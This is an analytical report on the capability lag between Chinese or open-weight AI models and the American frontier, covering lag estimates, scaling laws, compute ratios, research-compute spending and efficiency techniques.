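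The lag tends to be longer on tasks that take many steps. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports this pattern in cybersecurity. On 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of code, GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. UK AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. The four-month lag on narrow tasks is shorter than the six to ten months UK AISI measured through most of 2025.

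K3 got further into the same network but was still well short of the frontier. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The institutes also gave it 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. It turned none of them into attacks that run any code the attacker likes, while the best American models did so with about 20. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding that the lag in cybersecurity was still six to seven months in October, a gap that the front-end code ranking that summer did not show.

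Release dates also add noise. The lag grows by a day every day until a new Chinese model appears, then falls suddenly. People write about the lag in the weeks of big Chinese releases, when estimates of it are near their lowest. An average over many months, like Epoch's, avoids this problem but is slow to reflect a real change.

| Estimate | Chinese or open-weight model | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
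| Epoch AI, ECI | Best Chinese model each day | 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, ECI | Best open-weight model each day | January to May 2026 | 4 on average, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI, nine benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 |
| CAISI, nine benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | About 6 |
| UK AISI, cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
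| scaling01, ECI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Interconnects, judgement | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 3 to 5 |
| Mowshowitz, judgement | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | At least 4, probably 6 |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | Best open-weight models | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

A month of lag also represents a larger capability gap than it used to, or as Mowshowitz puts it, "the months are denser now". At the frontier's current pace of 14 ECI points a year, a six-month lag is 7 points. Models without long reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year, and at that pace the same 7 points would take 14 months. So the lag in months can shrink while the capability gap stays the same, because the leaders are improving faster.

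### Models that outsiders can't use

All these figures compare released models, but American companies also have stronger models that they release late or not at all. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, but gave access only to selected organizations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software. Anthropic's employees had been using a version since February 24, according to the model's documentation, which scaling01 cites. The public got a model of similar strength, Fable 5, on June 9, three and a half months after that internal use began.

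CAISI had access to Mythos Preview and could measure the difference. On ExploitBench, a test built on flaws in Chrome, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 scored 41%, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. GPT-5.5 had the best score of the publicly available models in the comparison, so comparing only released models would have shown an American lead of 20 percentage points instead of 36.

Hidden models have only a small effect on the lag in months, because the lag is measured from when American companies passed the Chinese model's level. Counting Mythos Preview from the day Anthropic's staff got it would move scaling01's estimate for K3 from 4.4–5.3 months to about 4.7–5.3. Hidden models matter more when estimating how long China will need to reach what American companies have now. In July scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement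 and more than a year after Anthropic began using it. This projection extrapolates from a fairly short trend, and its range is roughly nine to fourteen months after the announcement.

US government decisions have also delayed American models, which shortens the measured lag without any progress in China. Gordon reports that Washington temporarily put export controls on Mythos and Fable after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards, and at first told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners.

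Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too, but there are no comparable dates for when their staff began using them. The difference between the two countries' release delays distorts the measured lag. scaling01 guesses that American companies' more thorough safety testing adds about a month, but the difference could be several times that for a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic deliberately kept from the public.

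## Why ten times the compute buys a modest lead

AI models improve roughly with the logarithm of the compute used to train them, so going from ten units of compute to a hundred helps about as much as going from one to ten. By current estimates, bigger training runs and better methods together give the leading American companies the equivalent of another tenfold increase in compute about every eight months. A rival with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute should therefore be about eight months behind. Most measurements put the Chinese companies somewhat closer than that, so something else must be helping them, but it only has to account for a few months.

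### How loss falls with compute

Developers track the progress of pretraining with a number called the loss. For each token in a sample of text, they take the probability p that the model gave to that token when predicting it from the preceding text, and calculate −ln p. The loss is the average of these values. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave them 10% would have a loss of 2.30.

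In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that loss fell as a power of the compute C:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C₀ is a constant that sets the scale. Since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89, ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, and the next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

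Kaplan's team thought developers should spend most of their extra compute on bigger models. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed in 2022 that this was a mistake, and that the amount of text should grow about as fast as the model. They trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

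The 1.69 is a minimum that more compute can't lower, because nobody can fully predict what people will write next. The other two terms are the error added by having too small a model and too little training text. The equation is called the Chinchilla formula, after the model DeepMind built to test it. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

Those numbers give a loss of 1.94. Training compute is proportional to N times D, so a tenfold increase allows about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens, and the loss drops to 1.86. The probability that the model typically assigns to the right token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%, and another tenfold increase in compute raises it to 16.3%. These gains matter more than their size suggests, because many tokens are either obvious or pure guesswork, and the improvement probably comes mostly from tokens where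 understanding the text helps.

The exact constants are out of date. They apply to one type of model and one collection of text, and better data or methods shift the whole curve. Developers also often train smaller models on far more text than the formula recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. But the general pattern has held up well, with each tenfold increase in compute bringing a similar or slightly smaller improvement.

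Reinforcement learning added another way to use training compute. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published a chart in which accuracy on AIME problems rose in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025), a study that used more than 400,000 chip-hours, suggests that such a line is the middle of an S-shaped curve. As compute increases, the success rate climbs slowly, then steadily, and then levels off at a ceiling that depends on the training method. A company with ten times the chips but a poor method can therefore level off below a rival with a better one.

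The early gains from reinforcement learning took little compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and R1 took 4.0 × 10²⁴, less than a fifth more. Yet R1 scores 6.6 ECI points higher, equal to nearly six months of progress at the frontier's current pace. DeepSeek had enough compute to do this because nobody had yet used much on reinforcement learning. Once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pretraining, a company with few chips will struggle to manage the next tenfold increase.

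### From loss to test scores

Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do for its users, and test scores bring a distortion of their own. In Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the method behind the ECI, a model's score on a benchmark depends on its capability m and the benchmark's difficulty d:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(m − d)))

The slope a is large when all the questions are about equally hard. A model whose capability equals their difficulty gets half of them right. The graph of score against capability is an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

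Suppose ten times the compute raises a(m − d) by one on some benchmark. The same improvement would take a model from 50% to 73%, but only from 95% to 98%, or from 2% to 5%. Someone who saw only the 95% and the 98% might conclude that the two models were practically equal, while someone who saw the 50% and the 73% would think them a generation apart. Real benchmarks also have some wrong official answers, which can keep even a perfect model below 100%, and guessing gets 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options.

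This compression explains much of the pattern in CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4, where Claude Opus 4.6 won by 63% to 46% on abstract reasoning but only by 91% to 90% on graduate-level science. On a single curve with a constant slope, the difference in ability that produces a 17-point gap between 46% and 63% would produce a gap of about 5 points near the top, between 90% and 95%. Compression doesn't explain why the actual gap was only 1 point. The science test may have had a flatter slope or flawed questions, or DeepSeek may have tuned its model to that kind of test.

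The ECI is meant to undo this distortion, so it is a better scale on which to ask what compute buys. To find out, Ho and colleagues needed models that differed in compute and in little else. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because within each generation Meta had trained several sizes with the same recipe. Capability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the training compute F:

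m = k ln F + b

In this formula, b is the quality of the methods and data, and k is the gain from compute. k averaged 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 units. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above the first GPT-4, so ten times the compute covers a bit more than a third of the distance between them. Astral Codex Ten's estimate of between half and all of that distance looks too high.

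A difference of 0.39 units is about 9 ECI points. The three generations gave values of k from 0.12 to 0.20, so the difference could be from 6 to 11 points. Even that range may be too narrow for today's frontier models, because the Llama models in the sample all come from one company and predate reasoning models.

### Turning a ratio into months

To convert a compute ratio into a lag, suppose that the leader's effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows by a factor of g each year, and that the follower always has 1/R as much. The follower is now where the leader was when the leader had R times less. The leader needed the lag to grow by a factor of R, so g^lag = R, and therefore:

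lag in years = ln R / ln g

The gain from compute, k, cancels out because if capability rose more slowly with compute, the follower would be fewer points behind, but the leader would also have taken longer to gain those points. So the lag depends only on the compute ratio and on how fast the frontier is moving.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that frontier training compute grows by a factor of 5 a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Ho and colleagues' central estimate for algorithmic progress is a factor of 6 a year. Multiplying the two gives a g of about 30. With R = 10, the lag is 2.30 / 3.40 = 0.68 years, or about eight months. Pilz and Khan's interval for R, based on the top five developers in each country, is 6 to 18, which gives lags of six to ten months. Tripling the compute ratio adds only four months, so the imprecise chip counts affect the estimate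 less than one might expect.

The rate of algorithmic progress is much more uncertain. Earlier estimates were closer to 3 times a year, and Ho and colleagues' range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. The table shows the lag in months for several rates, assuming training compute always grows fivefold a year.

| Compute ratio R | No algorithmic progress (g = 5) | 3 times a year (g = 15) | 6 times a year (g = 30) | 50 times a year (g = 250) |
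|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 13 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| 18 | 22 | 13 | 10 | 6 |

The lag would be longer if the compute used in frontier training runs grew more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by only 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI. If training compute grew at that pace, a tenfold compute gap would mean a lag of ten months, but the capability gap would still be about 9 points.

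The result fits at least one set of published figures. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, written by Dan Wang in November 2026, puts US compute at seven times China's and the US lead at six to nine months. Wang doesn't derive one figure from the other, but the formula gives a seven-month lead for a sevenfold compute advantage.

The calculation assumes that both sides have equally good methods at any given moment. It also assumes a constant compute ratio; if the ratio widened, the follower would fall further behind over time. Finally, it assumes that the ratio between two countries' chips is also the ratio between their training runs, which is the assumption most likely to fail. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced American labs together probably used less than half. AI Futures Project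 relies on this point to explain why a fivefold American advantage would give a lead of only three to six months in its scenario. Both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses, but the contest is between single projects, so China could catch up by concentrating its chips better. That argument may be unnecessary, because at g = 30 a fivefold advantage gives a lead of just under six months anyway.

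Comparing individual companies doesn't settle which compute ratio to use. Parrack's ratio of 3.5 between two leading labs would mean a four-month lag and leave almost nothing to explain. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

### GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking

Comparing two actual training runs avoids the problem of the national ratio. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model that Moonshot released that November, took 4.2 × 10²⁴. The American model therefore had about 16 times the compute, and with g = 30 the formula predicts a gap of ten months. (With the more traditional assumptions of fourfold growth in compute and threefold algorithmic progress, g is 12 and the prediction is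 13 months.)

The actual gap was much smaller. GPT-5 scores 150 by definition, and Epoch AI's data from December 2025 gave Kimi K2 Thinking 145.05. At 14 points a year, the gap of about 5 points is about four months of progress. By September 2026, Epoch AI had revised K2 Thinking's score to 146.11, which cuts the gap to 3.9 points, or a little over three months.

The frontier's effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.6 in a little over three months. So OpenAI had 16 times as much compute as Moonshot, but its model's lead was only what 2.6 times the effective compute would produce. Something else made up the remaining factor of about six for Moonshot (or about five, using the older score).

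Part of it was time, because K2 Thinking came out three months after GPT-5. At sixfold algorithmic progress a year, three months of new methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.6. That leaves a factor of about four for distillation and for methods that were better than the general trend, including any that Moonshot copied. This is plausible, since Epoch AI guesses that distillation alone can save a "several-fold" amount of compute, though probably not tenfold.

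Comparing DeepSeek's R1 with OpenAI's o1 gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates R1's compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, very speculatively, o1's at 4 × 10²⁵, ten times as much. R1 came out a month after o1's full release and scores 3 points lower. That gap equals two and a half months of progress, but the formula predicts eight. This leaves a factor of about five in compute unexplained, or four after allowing for the extra month.

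The agreement between these two cases is less convincing than it looks, because both depend on guesses about what OpenAI did. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, and its o1 figure assumes that the model was built on GPT-4o and needed little compute for post-training. The unexplained factor of six would fall to two if GPT-5 took a third of the estimated compute, and rise to 18 if it took three times the estimate. The scores add less uncertainty. The 90% interval for K2 Thinking's score, from 143.6 to 147.5, puts the gap between 2 and 5.5 months and the factor between about three and eight.

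The choice of American model matters even more. xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run in Epoch AI's records, with a speculative estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 120 times K2 Thinking's compute, yet Grok 4 scores less than a point higher. xAI seems to have gotten unusually little from its compute, and using Grok 4 in the comparison would misleadingly make Moonshot look about a hundred times as efficient. GPT-5 is a fairer choice because it was the best model in the world when OpenAI released it.

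Counting only K2 Thinking's own training may also make Moonshot look more efficient than it is. Anthropic has accused the company of training on the outputs of Claude models. If K2 Thinking was trained on those outputs, it also benefited from Anthropic's compute, which the 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP figure doesn't include. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of algorithmic progress for this reason.

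The unexplained factor is smaller for Kimi K3. Epoch AI scores it at 157.33, nearly two points above scaling01's early estimate. The trend line for American frontier models reached that level around February 10, 2026, five months before K3's release. If the national compute ratio of ten is the right one, the formula predicts a lag of eight months, which leaves an unexplained factor of only a little over two.

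### When small differences matter

A few points of capability can still make a big difference to someone who wants an AI to work alone for hours, because errors accumulate. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one mistake at any step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the task with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. At 98% per step, the probability is only 13%, even though the two models would score almost the same on a benchmark of single steps. For a task of 300 steps, the probabilities fall to 5% and 0.2%. The better model has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, about twice the 34 steps that the other model can complete with the same chance.

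Ho and colleagues found something similar in real models. They compared their capability scores with time horizons measured by METR, an organization that tests AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given probability. The horizon grows exponentially with the capability score m, as e^(3.69m), which explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability, so it should make the horizon about four times as long. Even the 3.9-point ECI gap between Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 would mean GPT-5 could handle tasks nearly twice as long.

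So a modest lead in points can be a large one in practice, even though it is no longer in months. By the same relationship, the time horizon at the frontier grows more than sevenfold a year, so a fourfold difference is still about eight months of progress. The value of those months depends on how the model is used. A company that wants to hand over a full day's work may get little from a model that can manage only two-hour tasks, while someone who asks short questions may hardly notice the difference.

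The multiplication also exaggerates the problem, because real models can correct their own mistakes. If the 98% model corrected half of its errors, it would be as reliable as the 99% model is without checking. But checking takes inference compute, and Chinese companies have less of it.

Steps also vary in difficulty. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten. If every step were equally hard, that result would imply a success rate of about 93% per step, and K3 would have averaged 12 steps per attempt instead of 17. Ten attempts are too few to be sure, but the pattern suggests that K3 handled most steps easily and got stuck on a few hard ones. More training on the skills those hard steps require might help K3 more than a general improvement would.

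Chinese models may also be especially weak at long tasks, since UK AISI found GLM-5.2 further behind on the simulated attack than on narrow tasks. If GLM-5.2 were as reliable at each step as an American model from four months earlier, it would be as reliable over the whole task, so it would be four months behind on both long and short tasks. Unless the difference is chance, a single capability score therefore makes Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are on long tasks, the work that companies most want to automate.

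## How compute is divided between final runs, experiments and users

A tenfold gap between two countries' chips can coexist with a much smaller gap between their best training runs. The final training run, which produces the released model, uses a fairly small share of a company's chips for a few months. A Chinese company can therefore come much closer to an American rival in that run than in total compute, but it will have fewer chips left for experiments.

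### The $5.6 million run

DeepSeek's V3 is the standard example of a cheap final run. All its stages together, including one that taught the model to handle longer inputs, took 2.788 million H800 hours. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the company assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

The $5.6 million is what V3's final run would have cost on rented chips. DeepSeek had bought its chips, and at $25,000 each, roughly the manufacturer's price for an H100, 2,048 of them would cost about $51 million, not counting the building and the network. The $5.6 million also leaves out salaries and all earlier research, including any failed runs. DeepSeek had already tested two important parts of V3's design on an older model, V2. Some of V3's post-training data came from an R1-series model that DeepSeek had to train first. The final run went smoothly, and the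 engineers never had to go back to an earlier saved version.

A large company could afford even a much less economical run. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta used 30.84 million H100 hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as V3 or worse. That is 11 times as many hours as V3 took, but at $2 an hour they would cost only $62 million. Reinforcement learning was also cheap for some early reasoning models. For MiniMax-M1, from the Shanghai company MiniMax, it took 512 H800s three weeks and cost about $0.53 million, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

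V3's cluster was about one six-hundredth of the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that China had legally acquired by the end of 2025. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training GPT-5, a frontier model, took 20 times as many FLOP as V3. At the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, a run of that size would take 53 million chip-hours, or 25,000 chips for three months. Pilz and Khan expect the top five Chinese developers to have an average of about 300,000 H100-equivalents each at the end of 2026, so the run would occupy about 8% of that average.

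That leaves plenty of room now, but it won't for long if frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year. After one year of that growth, a frontier run would need more than 120,000 chips. That is 4% of the chips the average top-five American developer is expected to have, but about 40% of those expected for its Chinese counterpart. Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, so a run with a lot of it could need two or three times as many. A Chinese company would then have to use nearly all its chips to match the frontier run.

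### What else the research budget buys

Companies rarely reveal how they divide their compute. For OpenAI, Epoch AI started from investor documents seen by journalists. According to these documents, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, plus $1 billion as that year's share of research compute costs spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which brings the full cost of research compute to $2 billion and the total for developing models to $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final runs for OpenAI's models from that period. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. Middle values give about $400 million, most of the roughly $480 million for all the final runs.

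MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. This allowed Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, to repeat the exercise for two Chinese companies. They compared twelve months of each company's spending with the models it released in the twelve months starting one quarter later, because a company pays for a model before releasing it. They priced each final run with this formula:

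cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that a run achieves. Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35% for pretraining and less for reinforcement learning. They randomly sampled these and other uncertain inputs 50,000 times to see how much the result varied.

| Company and period | All research compute | Final runs | Share | Everything else |
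|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

Final runs were a minority of research compute at all three companies, by a wide enough margin that this finding probably holds. The exact shares are much less certain. About 40% of MiniMax's total comes from one video generator, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. In a separate breakdown, Epoch AI puts MiniMax's research compute at $142 million for the first three quarters of 2025, slightly more than the figure above for four quarters. The two figures can't both be right, and if the twelve-month total is higher, final runs made up a smaller share of MiniMax's research compute.

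Z.ai's figure covers only compute it bought from other companies. Its spending also rose steeply, and it spent $183 million of the $216 million in the last six months. Some of that probably paid for models released too late to count, which would make the share look too small.

The shares are also based on spending. Because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix bugs or restart failed jobs, final runs would make up a somewhat larger share of the operations performed.

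These figures help explain the small capability gap. OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax on research compute, but only 15 times as much on final runs. With effective compute at the frontier growing 30-fold a year, a ratio of 35 corresponds to a lag of more than twelve months, and a ratio of 15 to less than ten. Putting a larger share of its research compute into final runs would therefore shorten MiniMax's lag by almost three months, provided it lost nothing by doing fewer experiments. For Z.ai, the ratios are 23 and 18, and the lag shortens by only a month.

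OpenAI's spending then shifted further away from final runs. Epoch AI reports that its spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. The extra money went into other work, so Chinese companies did not have a bigger final run to match.

### Chips that serve users, and chips outside the race

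Inference also takes a large share of compute. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on it in 2024, bringing its compute bill for the year to $6.8 billion, of which final runs took 7%. In 2025 inference took about half of OpenAI's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's split that year at about 60% research and 40% inference, based on press reports of the company's projections. The Chinese start-ups had fewer users to serve. Research took 79% of MiniMax's compute spending in the first three quarters of 2025 and 95% of Z.ai's in the first half.

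Much of the American stock is outside the frontier race altogether. Epoch AI estimates what five American developers were using at the end of 2025, including chips they rented:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
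| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million worldwide by then, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter. The five developers therefore used about 38% of running compute, or half if installation takes two quarters. Google is the clearest example of a company whose chips mostly serve other purposes than frontier development. It owns far more compute than OpenAI uses, but about half goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind may have less than OpenAI.

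So a count of all American chips overstates the compute that any one Chinese company has to compete with. But China wouldn't necessarily catch up by giving all its chips to one project, which would have to take chips from Alibaba, ByteDance and everyone else just to match one American company. OpenAI has 1.74 million chips, while all Chinese companies together had about 2.5 million available at the end of 2025, including a mid-range estimate of smuggled chips and a low estimate of rented ones. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that puts OpenAI about level with the entire Chinese AI industry.

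### What the experiments are for

A developer starting a large training run risks a lot of compute on its chosen mix of training text, model design, schedule for adjusting the model's parameters and many smaller choices. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, on the need to be sure of the algorithm before paying for a long run. Developers usually test a choice by training small models that differ only in that respect and comparing them. DeepSeek trained pairs of 16-billion-parameter models to study a new way of spreading work across the parts of V3, and made other test runs to compare 8-bit with 16-bit arithmetic.

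Testing uses a lot of compute because a promising idea has to pass several rounds. Suppose a company tries 1,000 ideas in runs a thousandth the size of the final one, then the best 100 at a hundredth of full size, then the best ten at a tenth. Each round uses as much compute as the final run, so the final run accounts for a quarter of the total. That is close to MiniMax's share. OpenAI's research spending would cover about three times as much testing, relative to its final runs, as in this example.

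The larger tests are hard to skip. Epoch AI points out that some inventions save more compute in larger training runs, including the Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. Such an invention may show little benefit in a small test. Other ideas help small models but stop helping as models grow. A company with only enough compute for small tests will therefore reject some good ideas and waste part of its final run on bad ones.

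Reinforcement learning trials also have to run for a while, because a method that starts well can still level off below a slower one. Finding out which method works can take more compute than using it. Khatri and colleagues needed more than 400,000 chip-hours for such a study, while MiniMax needed 258,000 for the whole reinforcement learning stage of M1.

Concentrating compute on final runs leaves less for other research. A rival with a fifth of OpenAI's 2024 research budget could have paid for final runs as large as OpenAI's, but it would have had less than an eighth as much as OpenAI for everything else. With a tenth of the budget, it would have had almost nothing left.

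Good judgement can replace some of this compute. If one team's ideas work one time in five and another's one time in twenty, the first needs a quarter as many tests for each success. Researchers call this judgement "taste", and Epoch AI sees it in DeepSeek's inventions. Epoch also suggests that companies with few chips may be bolder. In its view, a shortage gives them more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute, and they would lose less from a failed run than OpenAI would. But it doesn't expect them to out-invent their richer rivals overall. Scaling laws and reasoning models came from OpenAI, and the Transformer from Google. Judgement probably depends partly on compute, because researchers learn what works by seeing the results of many experiments.

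### What Chinese researchers say about scarcity

At AGI-Next, a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, thought that American compute might be 10 to 100 times China's. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Lin said that OpenAI and others put huge amounts of compute into next-generation research, whereas at Alibaba "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute".

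Lin was giving an impression, and a hundredfold gap is far above any recent estimate of the national ratio. The range is more reasonable for individual companies, since OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax on research compute.

Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful about China's prospects. According to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), he considered Chinese researchers expert at getting the most out of very few chips, but thought they lacked the appetite for risk needed to "define the next paradigm". This seems to contradict Epoch's idea that scarcity makes companies bolder, but the two may be talking about different kinds of risk. DeepSeek took a risk by training V3 in 8-bit arithmetic, which nobody was known to have done with a model that large, but its aim was to make a familiar kind of model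 more cheaply. Yao wanted research that might lead to a different kind of model but could also produce nothing.

Nathan Lambert of Interconnects found similar scarcity when he visited Moonshot. He joked that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100-equivalents to work with, and the Moonshot researchers were shocked. DeepSeek had trained V3 on a cluster of about that size. Lambert's number is probably too high for an average, because half of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 would have given 3,000 each to only about 290 people.

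Lambert thinks Chinese companies can put a larger share of their compute into training because they have fewer users, but Lin describes a company whose customers leave almost no compute for research. They probably have different companies in mind. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, while the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai fit Lambert's description well. Even a start-up can lose this advantage if its model is popular enough. Moonshot, for example, had to stop taking new subscribers after releasing K3.

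### Do followers need fewer experiments?

A company that can run only a fraction as many experiments as the leaders need not fall steadily behind, because it can copy known methods and test only the ideas that have worked for the leaders. One speaker at AGI-Next said, in ChinaTalk's translation, that pretraining is hard, but that once somebody has proved it can be done, a Chinese team can usually work it out within months. By contrast, the speaker said, nobody knows how to do continual learning, in which a model would go on learning after its release, or even whether it is possible.

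Denain and Wu looked for this effect in the stock-market filings. If followers can skip much of the exploration, final runs should take a larger share of their research compute than they do at OpenAI. MiniMax's share, 22.6% against OpenAI's 9.6%, fits this prediction. Z.ai's 12.3% doesn't clearly fit, although Z.ai is also a follower with a tiny fraction of OpenAI's budget. MiniMax's lead also depends on its Hailuo video models. Without them, its share falls to 12.2% (90% interval 6.4% to 23.5%). That estimate is low because it removes the cost of Hailuo's final runs but not the cost of the research behind them. The comparison without Hailuo is also slightly unfair to MiniMax because OpenAI's share still includes a video model, Sora Turbo.

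More precise figures for the same three companies wouldn't settle the question, because a high share for final runs has two possible causes. MiniMax may run few experiments because it already knows what works, or because it lacks the compute to run more. Its accounts would look the same either way. To tell which is true, we would need to know what a follower does when it gets more chips. If it uses most of them for experiments, it probably had too little compute for experiments before.

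Epoch AI argues from the same accounts that copying can't replace research, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. In absolute terms, though, Z.ai spent about a twenty-fourth as much as OpenAI on everything except final runs, and a year later CAISI found its GLM-5.2 only six months behind the frontier. The comparison is rough, because Z.ai's spending had probably grown a lot in the meantime, but it suggests that a company can stay within months of the leaders while spending a small fraction of what they do on experiments, at least while the leaders are working on things that others can copy.

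Denain and Wu hoped that stock-market listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would provide better data. Anthropic's filing, which became public in October 2026, reported $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is more than Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute spending in all of 2025. But the investment research firm Sacra notes that this expense covers more than serving customers, so the total doesn't show how much Anthropic spent on experiments.

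## Algorithmic efficiency: getting more from each chip

Chinese developers have found many ways to get more work out of each chip, and they publish most of them. Their techniques reduce the arithmetic needed for each token, the memory needed for long texts and the time chips spend waiting for one another. But American companies can read the same papers, and a technique that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves a tenfold compute gap unchanged. So efficiency helps explain the small capability gap only if Chinese companies have gained more from it than American ones.

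### Using a small part of a large model

A Transformer is a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part lets a token use information from the tokens before it. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately, and it usually holds most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model splits the feed-forward part into many small networks, called experts. A router scores every expert for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run.

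That is how DeepSeek kept V3's training run down to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters work on any one token. In a dense model, every parameter works on every token, and at V3's total size the run would have taken:

6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 18 times as much and close to Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. At the same speed, pretraining would have taken DeepSeek's 2,048 chips 2.7 years instead of 54 days.

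The real saving is smaller, because a dense model with 671 billion parameters would also have been better than V3. A fairer comparison would be with a dense model of equal quality. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the saving at about twofold, based on earlier research. That figure is rough, and very sparse models may save more.

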